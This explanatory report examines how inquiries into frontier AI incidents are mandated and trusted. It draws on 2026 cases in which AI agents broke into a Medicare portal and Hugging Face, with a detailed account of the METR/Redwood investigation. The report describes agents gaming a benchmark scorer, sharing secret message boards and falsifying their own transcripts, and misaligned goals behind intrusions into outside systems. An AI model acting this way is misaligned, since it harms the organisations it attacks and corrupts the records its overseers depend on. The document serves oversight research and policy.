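# How international inquiries into frontier AI incidents could be mandated and trusted

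## What an international inquiry is, and who can investigate an AI incident today

An international inquiry is an investigation of a harmful or disputed event in which more than one state, or an international organisation, takes part by opening it, supplying its members or receiving its report. Its purpose is to produce an account of what happened that people who distrust one another can still use. Governments have used such inquiries after a naval shooting, air disasters, a reactor accident, chemical attacks and the outbreak of a pandemic. Some were ad hoc inquiries, which governments set up for one event and closed afterwards. Others were conducted by standing bodies that existed before the event. A national investigation is still national even if the company under examination is foreign, and it is often the only investigation available.

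AI has begun to cause events that call for the same treatment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models, while the risks are global. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the systems built on them, and a developer is the company that trains such a model. When a frontier system causes harm in a country that hosts no developer, the victims live under a different government from the people who can explain what happened.

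### Incidents, and what people want from an inquiry

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Many official definitions leave out near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act has a similar but stricter list for what it calls a "serious incident", under which disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

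California's law on frontier models, SB 53, lists four categories of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth can apply without any actual harm. It covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

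None of these definitions settles how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one model failing in the same way on a hundred websites is one incident or a hundred. An inquiry needs an answer before it starts, because its mandate (the written terms that fix what it may ask, do and conclude) has to name the event.

The mandate also has to specify what the inquiry must produce. Fact-finding establishes what happened and how. Attribution identifies who or what was responsible, and a recommendation states what someone should do about it, with or without binding force. These tasks are easy to confuse, and in an AI case they require rather different evidence. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, breaks into a server run by an agency. Investigators may be able to tell from server logs exactly which commands arrived and when. They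 would need other evidence to decide whether responsibility lies with the way the developer trained the model, with the engineers who ran it without safeguards, or partly with the agency that left a security flaw in its website, and their answer may determine who pays.

Whether an inquiry assigns blame also affects which facts it can obtain. A company that would show its records to investigators who want only to prevent a recurrence has good reason to withhold them from investigators who will assign blame. A safety investigation is meant to avoid this problem. Its purpose is prevention, and it has no power to assign blame or liability, so if either is to be assigned, another body must do it.

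### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

An investigator of a frontier AI incident would want at least four things, and the developer usually has all of them.

The most direct evidence is the transcript, the record of an agent's actions during one run and, where the developer kept it, its written reasoning. Investigators can also use the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds to an input. With the weights, they can run the same model again under similar conditions and see how often it does the same thing, which a single transcript can't show. The training data and the record of what training rewarded can help explain why the model had that tendency. The developer's staff know which safeguards were off, who approved the run, and who noticed what.

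Sidhu and colleagues similarly distinguish technical context, such as an agent's actions and permissions, from organisational context, such as documented safeguards and approval pathways. They find that regulations and standards typically make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system mainly responsible for monitoring it, since those organisations have the operational data. This is a sensible way to catch problems early, but it also leaves the data with the party that has the most to lose from an investigation.

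Outsiders can discover some things about an incident on their own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The owner of a compromised server also has its logs. But those logs record what reached that server, and give little evidence of why the model targeted it or how many other systems the model tried. Even if a developer volunteers transcripts, readers have to trust that it selected them fairly and altered nothing, unless there is a chain of custody, which is a documented record of who held each piece of evidence and whether anyone could have changed it.

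### The Medicare portal

A 2026 event in Australia shows how this works across a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on government emails and text messages.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It ran without the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information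 or credentials.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing old runs after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after that record, by emailing an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

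There were two delays, and the longer one was OpenAI's. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, acknowledged this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, saying OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" had OpenAI not sent its email. This is probably the most important admission in the case, since it means the state whose server the agent entered knew about the event only because the company responsible chose to report it.

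### What Australia's parliament could ask, and what it could not compel

Two parliamentary committees took an interest in the breach, but neither was set up to investigate it. The Senate referred the first inquiry to its environment and communications committee in May, before the breach. The terms of reference in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) cover the regulation of data centres and their effects on communities, water and energy. The committee could consider the breach only under the final clause, "any other related matters". Parliament created the second committee, a joint select committee on AI, on 20 August to examine subjects ranging from jobs and copyright to national security. At that point OpenAI had a record of the breach, but the Australian government did not.

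The Senate committee invited Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, to a hearing on 1 October, but neither agreed to come. Stan (2026) reported in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* that OpenAI said the invitation had arrived too late, and that a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had asked for another date for the same reason. OpenAI instead sent Kwon to the joint committee, which had not asked for Altman.

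According to the Parliament of Australia's guide to Senate practice, the Australian Senate can order people to attend and produce documents, and can punish a refusal as contempt, with up to six months in prison or a fine of up to $5,000 for a person and $25,000 for a corporation. Joint committees follow the Senate's standing orders, according to an older Parliament of Australia handbook. In practice, committees rely on invitations and rarely summon anyone.

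The main limit on these powers is the border. A foreigner in Australia can be summoned, and so can a local company with a foreign parent. But the guide advises that it would not be fair to summon a witness to give evidence from overseas, or to take action in Australia against such a witness for failing to cooperate. An order to produce documents could therefore in principle have reached Kwon while he was in Sydney, but not Altman in the United States or the engineers who ran the agent. It would also have had little force against Anthropic's two witnesses, who spoke by video link. A fine of $25,000 is also little threat to a company that said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing its own records.

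The committee members also had to rely on the companies to search those records. OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar events, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon told the committee that the company had found no further cases involving Australian websites beyond those already public. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told it that his company had found none at all after reviewing "hundreds of millions of transcripts", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported. Both answers may well be true, but their reliability depends on how the companies searched.

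Parliament obtained more information from its own government. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, which is why the Australian side of the chronology is so exact. The corresponding OpenAI entry is a single line stating that the security team had documented the incident "by this date".

### Who may investigate now

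The laws that apply to frontier developers mostly oblige them to report. Much less often do they let an outsider look.

The AI Act goes furthest. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, Article 73 requires the provider, in most cases the company that built the system, to report a serious incident within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted, within ten days if someone dies, and within fifteen days otherwise. The provider must also be the first to investigate, and must do so without delay. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, which is a modest but useful rule for preserving evidence. However, the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55, which requires their providers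 to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay".

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also had its own powers over providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model directly, including through access to source code, and to appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider that refuses, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the Act covers providers that put models on the EU market wherever they are established, so these powers also apply to American companies that do so.

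These powers have a different purpose from an inquiry's, though. The Commission may use them to check compliance with the Act or to examine systemic risks in the EU. It could ask about a particular incident while doing so, but it has no duty to reconstruct the event or publish an account of it. Neither article provides for entering a building or summoning an engineer. It is also unclear whether the powers cover internal models, such as the agent in the Medicare case, because the Act's rules apply mainly to models on the market and its recitals exclude some that a company uses purely internally.

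California's SB 53 is narrower. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office reviews the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand transcripts or question staff. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the law, but such a case would be more about a missing or false report than about the incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident and also depends on the developer's own report.

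By OpenAI's account, nobody died, no infrastructure stopped working and no personal data leaked in the Medicare breach. Under these definitions, it looks like a near miss, and it probably falls below the thresholds for a serious incident in the AI Act and a critical safety incident in California. (The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory might owe a report under the code.) Even a hundred minor break-ins by one company's agents might never have to be reported under the two laws. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison which found that neither law has a mechanism for combining related incidents that are individually too small to report.

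Of these laws, only the EU's gives an outside body a clear power to compel evidence from a developer, and a single incident would at most be an occasion to use it. The Australian Senate can compel evidence on any subject, but only from people and companies within its reach. Most other countries have weaker powers. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own, and found that none outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds.

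On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require frontier companies to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation, under a new regulator. Under the joint committee's final report, as summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), evaluators would have "employee-like access" inside the laboratories. None of this is law yet. Evaluation and audit are also not quite the same as an inquiry, because an auditor checks whether a company keeps to its rules over a period and may never examine a particular incident.

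Any international inquiry into an AI incident will face the same doubts as every earlier inquiry, and five questions cover most of them. Who opened the inquiry, and did they have a stake in the outcome? Did its mandate cover facts, attribution, recommendations, or some mixture? Who sat on it, and who chose them? What evidence did it examine directly, and what did it rely on the party under investigation to provide? Who accepted the result, especially among those it embarrassed? The answers determine what might be called evidential trust, meaning how far a reader is justified in changing a belief because an inquiry reported a finding.

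## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI, 2026

The review that found the Medicare breach began with a larger event, the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Over five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the program that would score their work. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week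 to realise its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

OpenAI then allowed an outside investigation. Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, were staff at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests whether frontier models could pose catastrophic risks and has worked with most of the large American developers. The third was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and, at unusual length, the conditions of the investigation. A United Nations scientific panel has since used the report.

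### The terms

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work that evening. They expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI twice invited them back.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to an internal system the agents later misused, and ended on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but they had no mandate to check the start date, and almost everything they read came from 7 July or later.

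The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part and whether OpenAI meant to release them, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

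The ExploitGym benchmark, which other researchers built, was part of the cause. ExploitGym estimates that between 30% and 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement barred the investigators from asking how the behaviour arose in OpenAI's training. One of the company's researchers told them that it had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why the agents took instructions from strangers on a message board, but the investigators could not pursue it. Readers therefore learn very little about whether OpenAI's training was also part of the cause.

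The agreement also barred the investigators from examining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The dates it set excluded further activity. OpenAI had said in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. In practice, the mandate was to establish facts about the agents, and it covered little of the company's own conduct.

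OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, with one exception: the investigators had secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of their work in a general way. Where OpenAI cut something, the two sides tried to agree on a sentence telling the reader so. The first page states that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

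This device gives readers some assurance. They can't see what is missing, but they know that three named people would have had to sign a false statement for something important to be removed without notice. However, the investigators decide what counts as important, and outsiders can't check their decisions. Some of the acknowledged cuts were also substantial. OpenAI removed some of the context on how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty to be published, so much of what the public reads is paraphrase. Under one chart, the investigators warn that they may have rounded the figures in a way they deliberately don't describe.

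METR took no fee, as is its policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. They used it for the investigation itself, so it looks more like a subsidy than a reward. METR could probably have paid for this, since its *Updates* records around $71 million in donor commitments in the six months to August, but it could not have bought the capacity on the open market. To get through the evidence in time, the investigators needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute. They therefore depended on OpenAI mainly for access, and more money would not have changed that.

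OpenAI published its own account of the incident the same day, 26 August, drawing partly on the investigators' findings. The investigators had not seen the account beforehand and did not vouch for anything in it.

### How more evidence changed the report

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected and a partial copy of the message board with about 150,000 entries. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, again selected by OpenAI, and then a full copy of the main board with 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. (Most entries were fragments of files, so there were far fewer messages than entries.) In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or how much was missing.

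On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records, but said they would accept the existing ones if they could describe the gaps plainly. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

The investigation's most useful method came from the second visit, on 5 and 6 August. OpenAI explained that it had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs connected with the intrusion. To estimate what share of the activity this search had caught, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the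 attack and put the share at roughly 30%.

The three investigators had been trying to reconstruct an attack by about 700 agents from less than a third of the relevant activity. They said in their draft of 7 August that they might be missing important events. Five days later, OpenAI invited them to come and examine a more complete record of the activity.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the set consisted of the two models' ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that included the address of the main message board in their text. Anyone with access to OpenAI's records could apply that rule again and compare the results, which isn't possible when the selection depends on someone's judgment of what is relevant. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts. They repeated their test with 100 random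 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, they found an agent that had probably written the message or the script behind it, and one remained unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the dataset captured slightly over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had gaps.

The report changed a lot as a result. After the second visit, the investigators understood the main types of message but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With nearly complete transcripts, they could see which agent had written and read each message, and put the agents' large joint projects in order. They found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared all over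 the board, was the name of an agent and not, as they had thought, a stage in one of the projects. That agent had handed out about a tenth of all the assignments.

If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the public report would have missed most of this. The investigators had no power to compel OpenAI, but they had measured how much was missing and were free to publish that as a limitation. This seems to have been enough to persuade OpenAI, which wanted a credible report, but it might be much less effective with a company that didn't.

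OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so comparing them would expose anything missing from the transcripts alone but not anything missing from both. The investigators could not look directly in OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. They found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services, though the investigators' searches suggested that this was a small minority of the relevant traffic.

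The Decoder reported in July that the attack aimed to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many were already confident that their own tasks had no solution. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. The agents were probably after more than the answers, but the ratio between the two motives is less reliable.

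### Falsified records and an AI analyst

The agents under investigation tampered with the evidence while they were working, whereas inquiries normally have to guard against tampering after the event. The agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly, although OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. They succeeded in parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), which show false results or commands that never ran.

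All the cases of falsified records that the investigators found were small and obvious trials. In one, a command that should have printed one word appears in the transcript with another. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, and the investigators found no case of an agent falsifying its record to hide the attack from people. They admit that successful falsification on a larger scale might leave no trace. They argue against this possibility because the agents shared their techniques openly and improved them step by step, so an agent that learned to erase its tracks completely would be expected to leave some half-successful attempts along the way. The investigators found no such attempts, which is decent support for their argument but still an inference from absence.

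There is a similar doubt about the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. OpenAI says agents had obtained administrator rights by 19 July over the machines that held the board, so they could have deleted or edited messages before the board was copied. The investigators could not check this because they had no transcripts from those last days. They thought tampering was unlikely, because the deletion attempts they did see had failed and the agents had little reason to try. They also had OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, and noticed nothing to contradict it. A formal chain of custody would have replaced some of this judgement with records. The usual remedy is to seal a copy early, but even an early copy would have contained the agents' own falsifications.

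Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the three investigators could not have read even 1% of the material in six days. So they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents.

Wijk and colleagues report that Sol left out a large part of the data when preparing an early chart, and that they took some time to notice. Sol also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had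 a second copy of Sol review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. They found no instance of Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

This affects some findings much more than others. Readers can rely on the number of messages on the board and the identity of the agents that wrote them, because these come largely from text searches and from tracing that the investigators could test. The weakest findings are those about how rarely something happened. The report says that agents very rarely wrote about evading detection by humans, and that only between three and six considered alerting anyone to the attack. Both claims depend on Sol having recognised such passages, and an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified transcripts.

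The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help, and they are surely right. Another developer's model might have had less in common with the agents under investigation, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. A model with published weights, running on OpenAI's own machines, would avoid that problem but would probably be worse at reading the records. Any inquiry into an incident of this size will have to choose between the same options.

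### What a full investigation would need

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wanted investigators to answer two groups of questions. The first concerns the behaviour itself: which models did what, under which safeguards, with what reasoning, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second concerns the causes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. The investigation at OpenAI covered much of the first group and none of the second, and the investigators' access fell similarly short of what METR had wanted.

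| What METR said a full investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No use of the main model, which made up about 95% of the agents; use of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly to analyse records |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, with slightly over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
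| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| For deeper work, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

METR had allowed for narrower investigations that could establish basic facts quickly, and the August report is brief, as its title indicates. A longer investigation was supposed to follow a brief one, but nobody has announced one for this incident.

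The most serious gap is in the first row. OpenAI calls the main model HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to research. It told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This is easy to defend as a safety measure, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could find out how likely the attack had been. Since OpenAI described encrypting the model rather than deleting it, an inquiry with the power to compel access might still be able to examine it.

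What such an inquiry could learn depends on its access to the model. People who audit AI models usually distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an investigator can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to run the model a hundred times in a copy of the original situation, count how often it attacks, then change one thing and count again. Suppose HPIM attacked in sixty runs out of a hundred when its task was impossible and in two when the task could be done. That would be much better evidence that the benchmark mattered than any transcript. Black-box access is less useful for showing that a danger has gone, because a model may behave well in tests that look like tests. It also does little to explain the behaviour it reveals.

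Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. People use the term loosely, but it commonly covers the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible next words, and sometimes the written reasoning that a developer hides from ordinary users. An investigator could use the probabilities to judge whether a decision to attack was nearly certain or an unlikely outcome that happened by chance. The written reasoning can show which considerations came up before the decision, but it is text that the model produced and may leave out something that influenced the result.

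An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can examine its internal activity as it works, alter that activity to see what changes, and train the model further. For example, HPIM's written reasoning rarely mentioned evading humans, but an investigator could look for internal signs that it was taking human observers into account even when it wrote nothing about them. An investigator could also test a developer's claim to have removed a behaviour by checking whether a little extra training quickly brings it back. But the methods for reading a model's internal activity are still immature, and a finding that depends on them would be hard to explain to a hostile government. Even with the weights, an investigator would need the training records to find out where a behaviour came from.

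The August investigation does not fit on this scale. The investigators did not have even black-box access to the main model, but they had the raw reasoning from more than a thousand past runs, which most outside auditors never see. They could therefore establish what the agents did and what reasons they gave at the time, but not how often the same model would do it again.

### The argument over independence

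Critics of the report have mostly been kind to its authors but have objected to the terms of the investigation. They complain that its scope left out the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which no outsider had examined and which may be more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. Some noted that the agents' unsanctioned message boards went back to May, and argued that the investigators should have insisted on seeing how the practice began or else withdrawn publicly. A public withdrawal would have been embarrassing because OpenAI had already announced that METR would assess the incident.

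They objected as strongly to OpenAI's editorial control. The company under investigation could cut text, comment on emphasis and tone, and decide whether to give the same investigators access again. The critics argued that the result would not count as independent in any other industry, and that OpenAI got credit for openness without accepting much scrutiny. Several wanted a law letting a public agency investigate without an invitation, as US transport investigators can.

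The investigation also had strengths. METR says that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and reports any that remain, and here it reported them in detail. Almost every fact the critics used came from the report itself, which lists the excluded topics and who chose the dates, and gives a day-by-day history of the drafts and OpenAI's comments on them. Few commissioned investigations publish anything similar. Wijk and colleagues also credit OpenAI with answering questions freely and supplying more data when asked, while its staff were still investigating the incident themselves. If the investigators had withdrawn in July, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

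METR relies on good relationships with AI companies. In a footnote, the authors admit they were aware while working that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They say they stand by their substantive claims regardless.

Any investigator who needs an invitation has this incentive, and most would not mention it. The disclosure helps readers judge which parts of the report to rely on. The pressure is unlikely to have much changed specific factual claims, such as the number of agents that joined the attack, because the investigators would have had to state something false. It would show in emphasis, tone, and the choice of which of two accurate sentences to print. Readers may therefore want to discount the report's description of the investigation as "an excellent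 precedent" more than the figures around it.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR broader terms. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company had begun searching its own records after the Hugging Face attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

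Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, which used AI agents to cover about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth case, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing records for an outside investigator had therefore led to a discovery before METR reported anything.

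Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This search is probably the basis for the assurance Dave Orr gave the Australian committee in October. It has the weakness that troubled Wijk and colleagues, because the developer used its own model to judge the conduct of related models.

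The agreement Anthropic announced on 9 September would give METR eight weeks, or longer if both sides agreed. METR could read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. Both terms are clear improvements on those at OpenAI. The wider transcripts would let METR investigate whether the incidents were part of a pattern, which it could not do in August.

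The result is harder to establish. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the Anthropic incidents, but this proves little because the list also omitted the Hugging Face report, which METR had published. METR released two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, but neither is the report on the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed only an internal company document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is part of a much larger study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this study is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

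The two reviews show how much the rules can vary, even when the same investigator reviews the same company twice within three weeks. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review but did not, and it made no redactions. In the November review, it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted heavily. The cuts limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to move faster. He also accepted, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that redacting so much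 "makes it harder for others to check METR's work".

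## The UN scientific panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly had created a year earlier, published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. It used as evidence the report that METR and Redwood's investigators had published in August, less than four weeks before. This is probably the closest any AI incident has come to an international inquiry, although the panel seems to have relied on what others had already found.

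### The panel and its mandate

The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members from a shortlist drawn up by the UN Secretary-General. The first members took their seats in February 2026, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. They serve in a personal capacity, so none of them represents a government or an employer. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

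The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The panel documents where scientists agree and disagree. Its work should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can set out options for governments but can't tell them which to choose. It writes an annual report and shorter thematic briefs on new developments to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

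According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence during the negotiations. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 member states could amend the annual report by a two-thirds vote and any council member could add a dissenting footnote.

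The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, states that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. This is slow and lets them weaken the text, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it as biased later. No government has committed itself to anything in the AI panel's brief, but the panel published it ten weeks after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years.

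### What the brief reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's website summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers May to July 2026, a longer period than the August report covers, and includes the agents' activity in training as well as in tests. It notes that no human directed the individual steps.

The panel's brief then distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, an AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and a more competent system would make fewer such mistakes. The second is misalignment, in which a capable system's actions consistently work towards a goal that conflicts with what its user intended. Greater competence can make misalignment worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails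 Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as calling the incident "a documented example of this second pattern".

The panel also explains how training can produce such goals. One route is reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. Another is reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen, and says no reliable estimate exists. It notes that some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think them highly unlikely. But the panel does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, and argues that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

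The panel reports that four safeguards failed at once, namely network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response. It discusses defence in depth, which means combining several protections because any one may fail. It also reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and considers whether legal liability and insurance could give companies a reason to be careful. It presents all of these as options. The panel's best argument for international action is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

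### The evidence behind it

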